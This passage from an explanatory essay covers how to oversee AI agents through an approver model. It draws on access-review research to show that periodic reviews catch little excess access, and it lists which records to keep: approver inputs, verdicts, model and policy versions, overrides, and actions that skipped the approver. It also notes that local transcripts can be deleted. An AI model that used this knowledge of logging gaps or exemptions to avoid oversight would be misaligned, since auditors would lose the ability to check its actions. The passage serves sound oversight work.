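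Exceptions also accumulate, and companies' experience with employee access rights suggests that periodic reviews won't remove many of them. Regulations often require managers to confirm regularly that their staff still need the access they have. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten experts how much access in medium and large organizations was excessive, and their estimates averaged 22.8%. In an earlier case study that the paper cites, reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the rights they examined. If both figures held in one company, its reviewers would remove at most about a twentieth of the excessive access.

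The comparison is rough because one number is expert opinion and the other comes from a single case study. But such reviews could plausibly become a formality. At large companies, hundreds of managers may have to review more than 100,000 access rights, often with unclear names, on top of their normal work. They also have a reason to keep rights in place, because revoking one might stop a colleague from working and lead to an immediate complaint.

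Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 102 university participants reviewed the access rights of a fictitious marketing department. The form preselected "accept" for some participants, "reject" for others, and nothing for the rest. Preselecting an answer significantly changed how many rights people revoked, saved time, and reduced frustration. But Baumer and colleagues concluded that improving the overall quality of decisions would take more advanced methods.

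ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications* argues that periodic reviews are more likely to be worthwhile where people grant and remove access by hand than where the process is automated. An approver's exceptions can also be managed automatically. Each could expire after 90 days unless its owner asks to renew it, and the renewal request could show which actions, if any, the exception has let through. Reviewers would then have a short list of specific cases to judge.

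### What to keep on record

For each decision, an organization should save exactly what the approver read, the proposed action, the verdict and any explanation. It should also save the versions of the agent model, the approver model and the policy, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether a change in the denial rate came from the agent or the approver. The record should include any override, repeated request or harm that follows the verdict. The organization should also log actions that skipped the approver, with the rule or exemption that let them through.

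The record should also include users' prompts, as OpenAI's logs do. Without them, a reviewer could see that an agent deleted three branches but not whether anyone had asked it to.

Codex also stores session transcripts on the user's computer by default. Developers can use these to study past denials, but an auditor shouldn't depend on a copy that the developer can delete. Codex can export its logs to a central system, where an organization can prevent the people under audit from changing them. The exported logs may contain passwords and customers' data, so reviewers should normally work from a redacted copy, and only a few people should have access to the originals.
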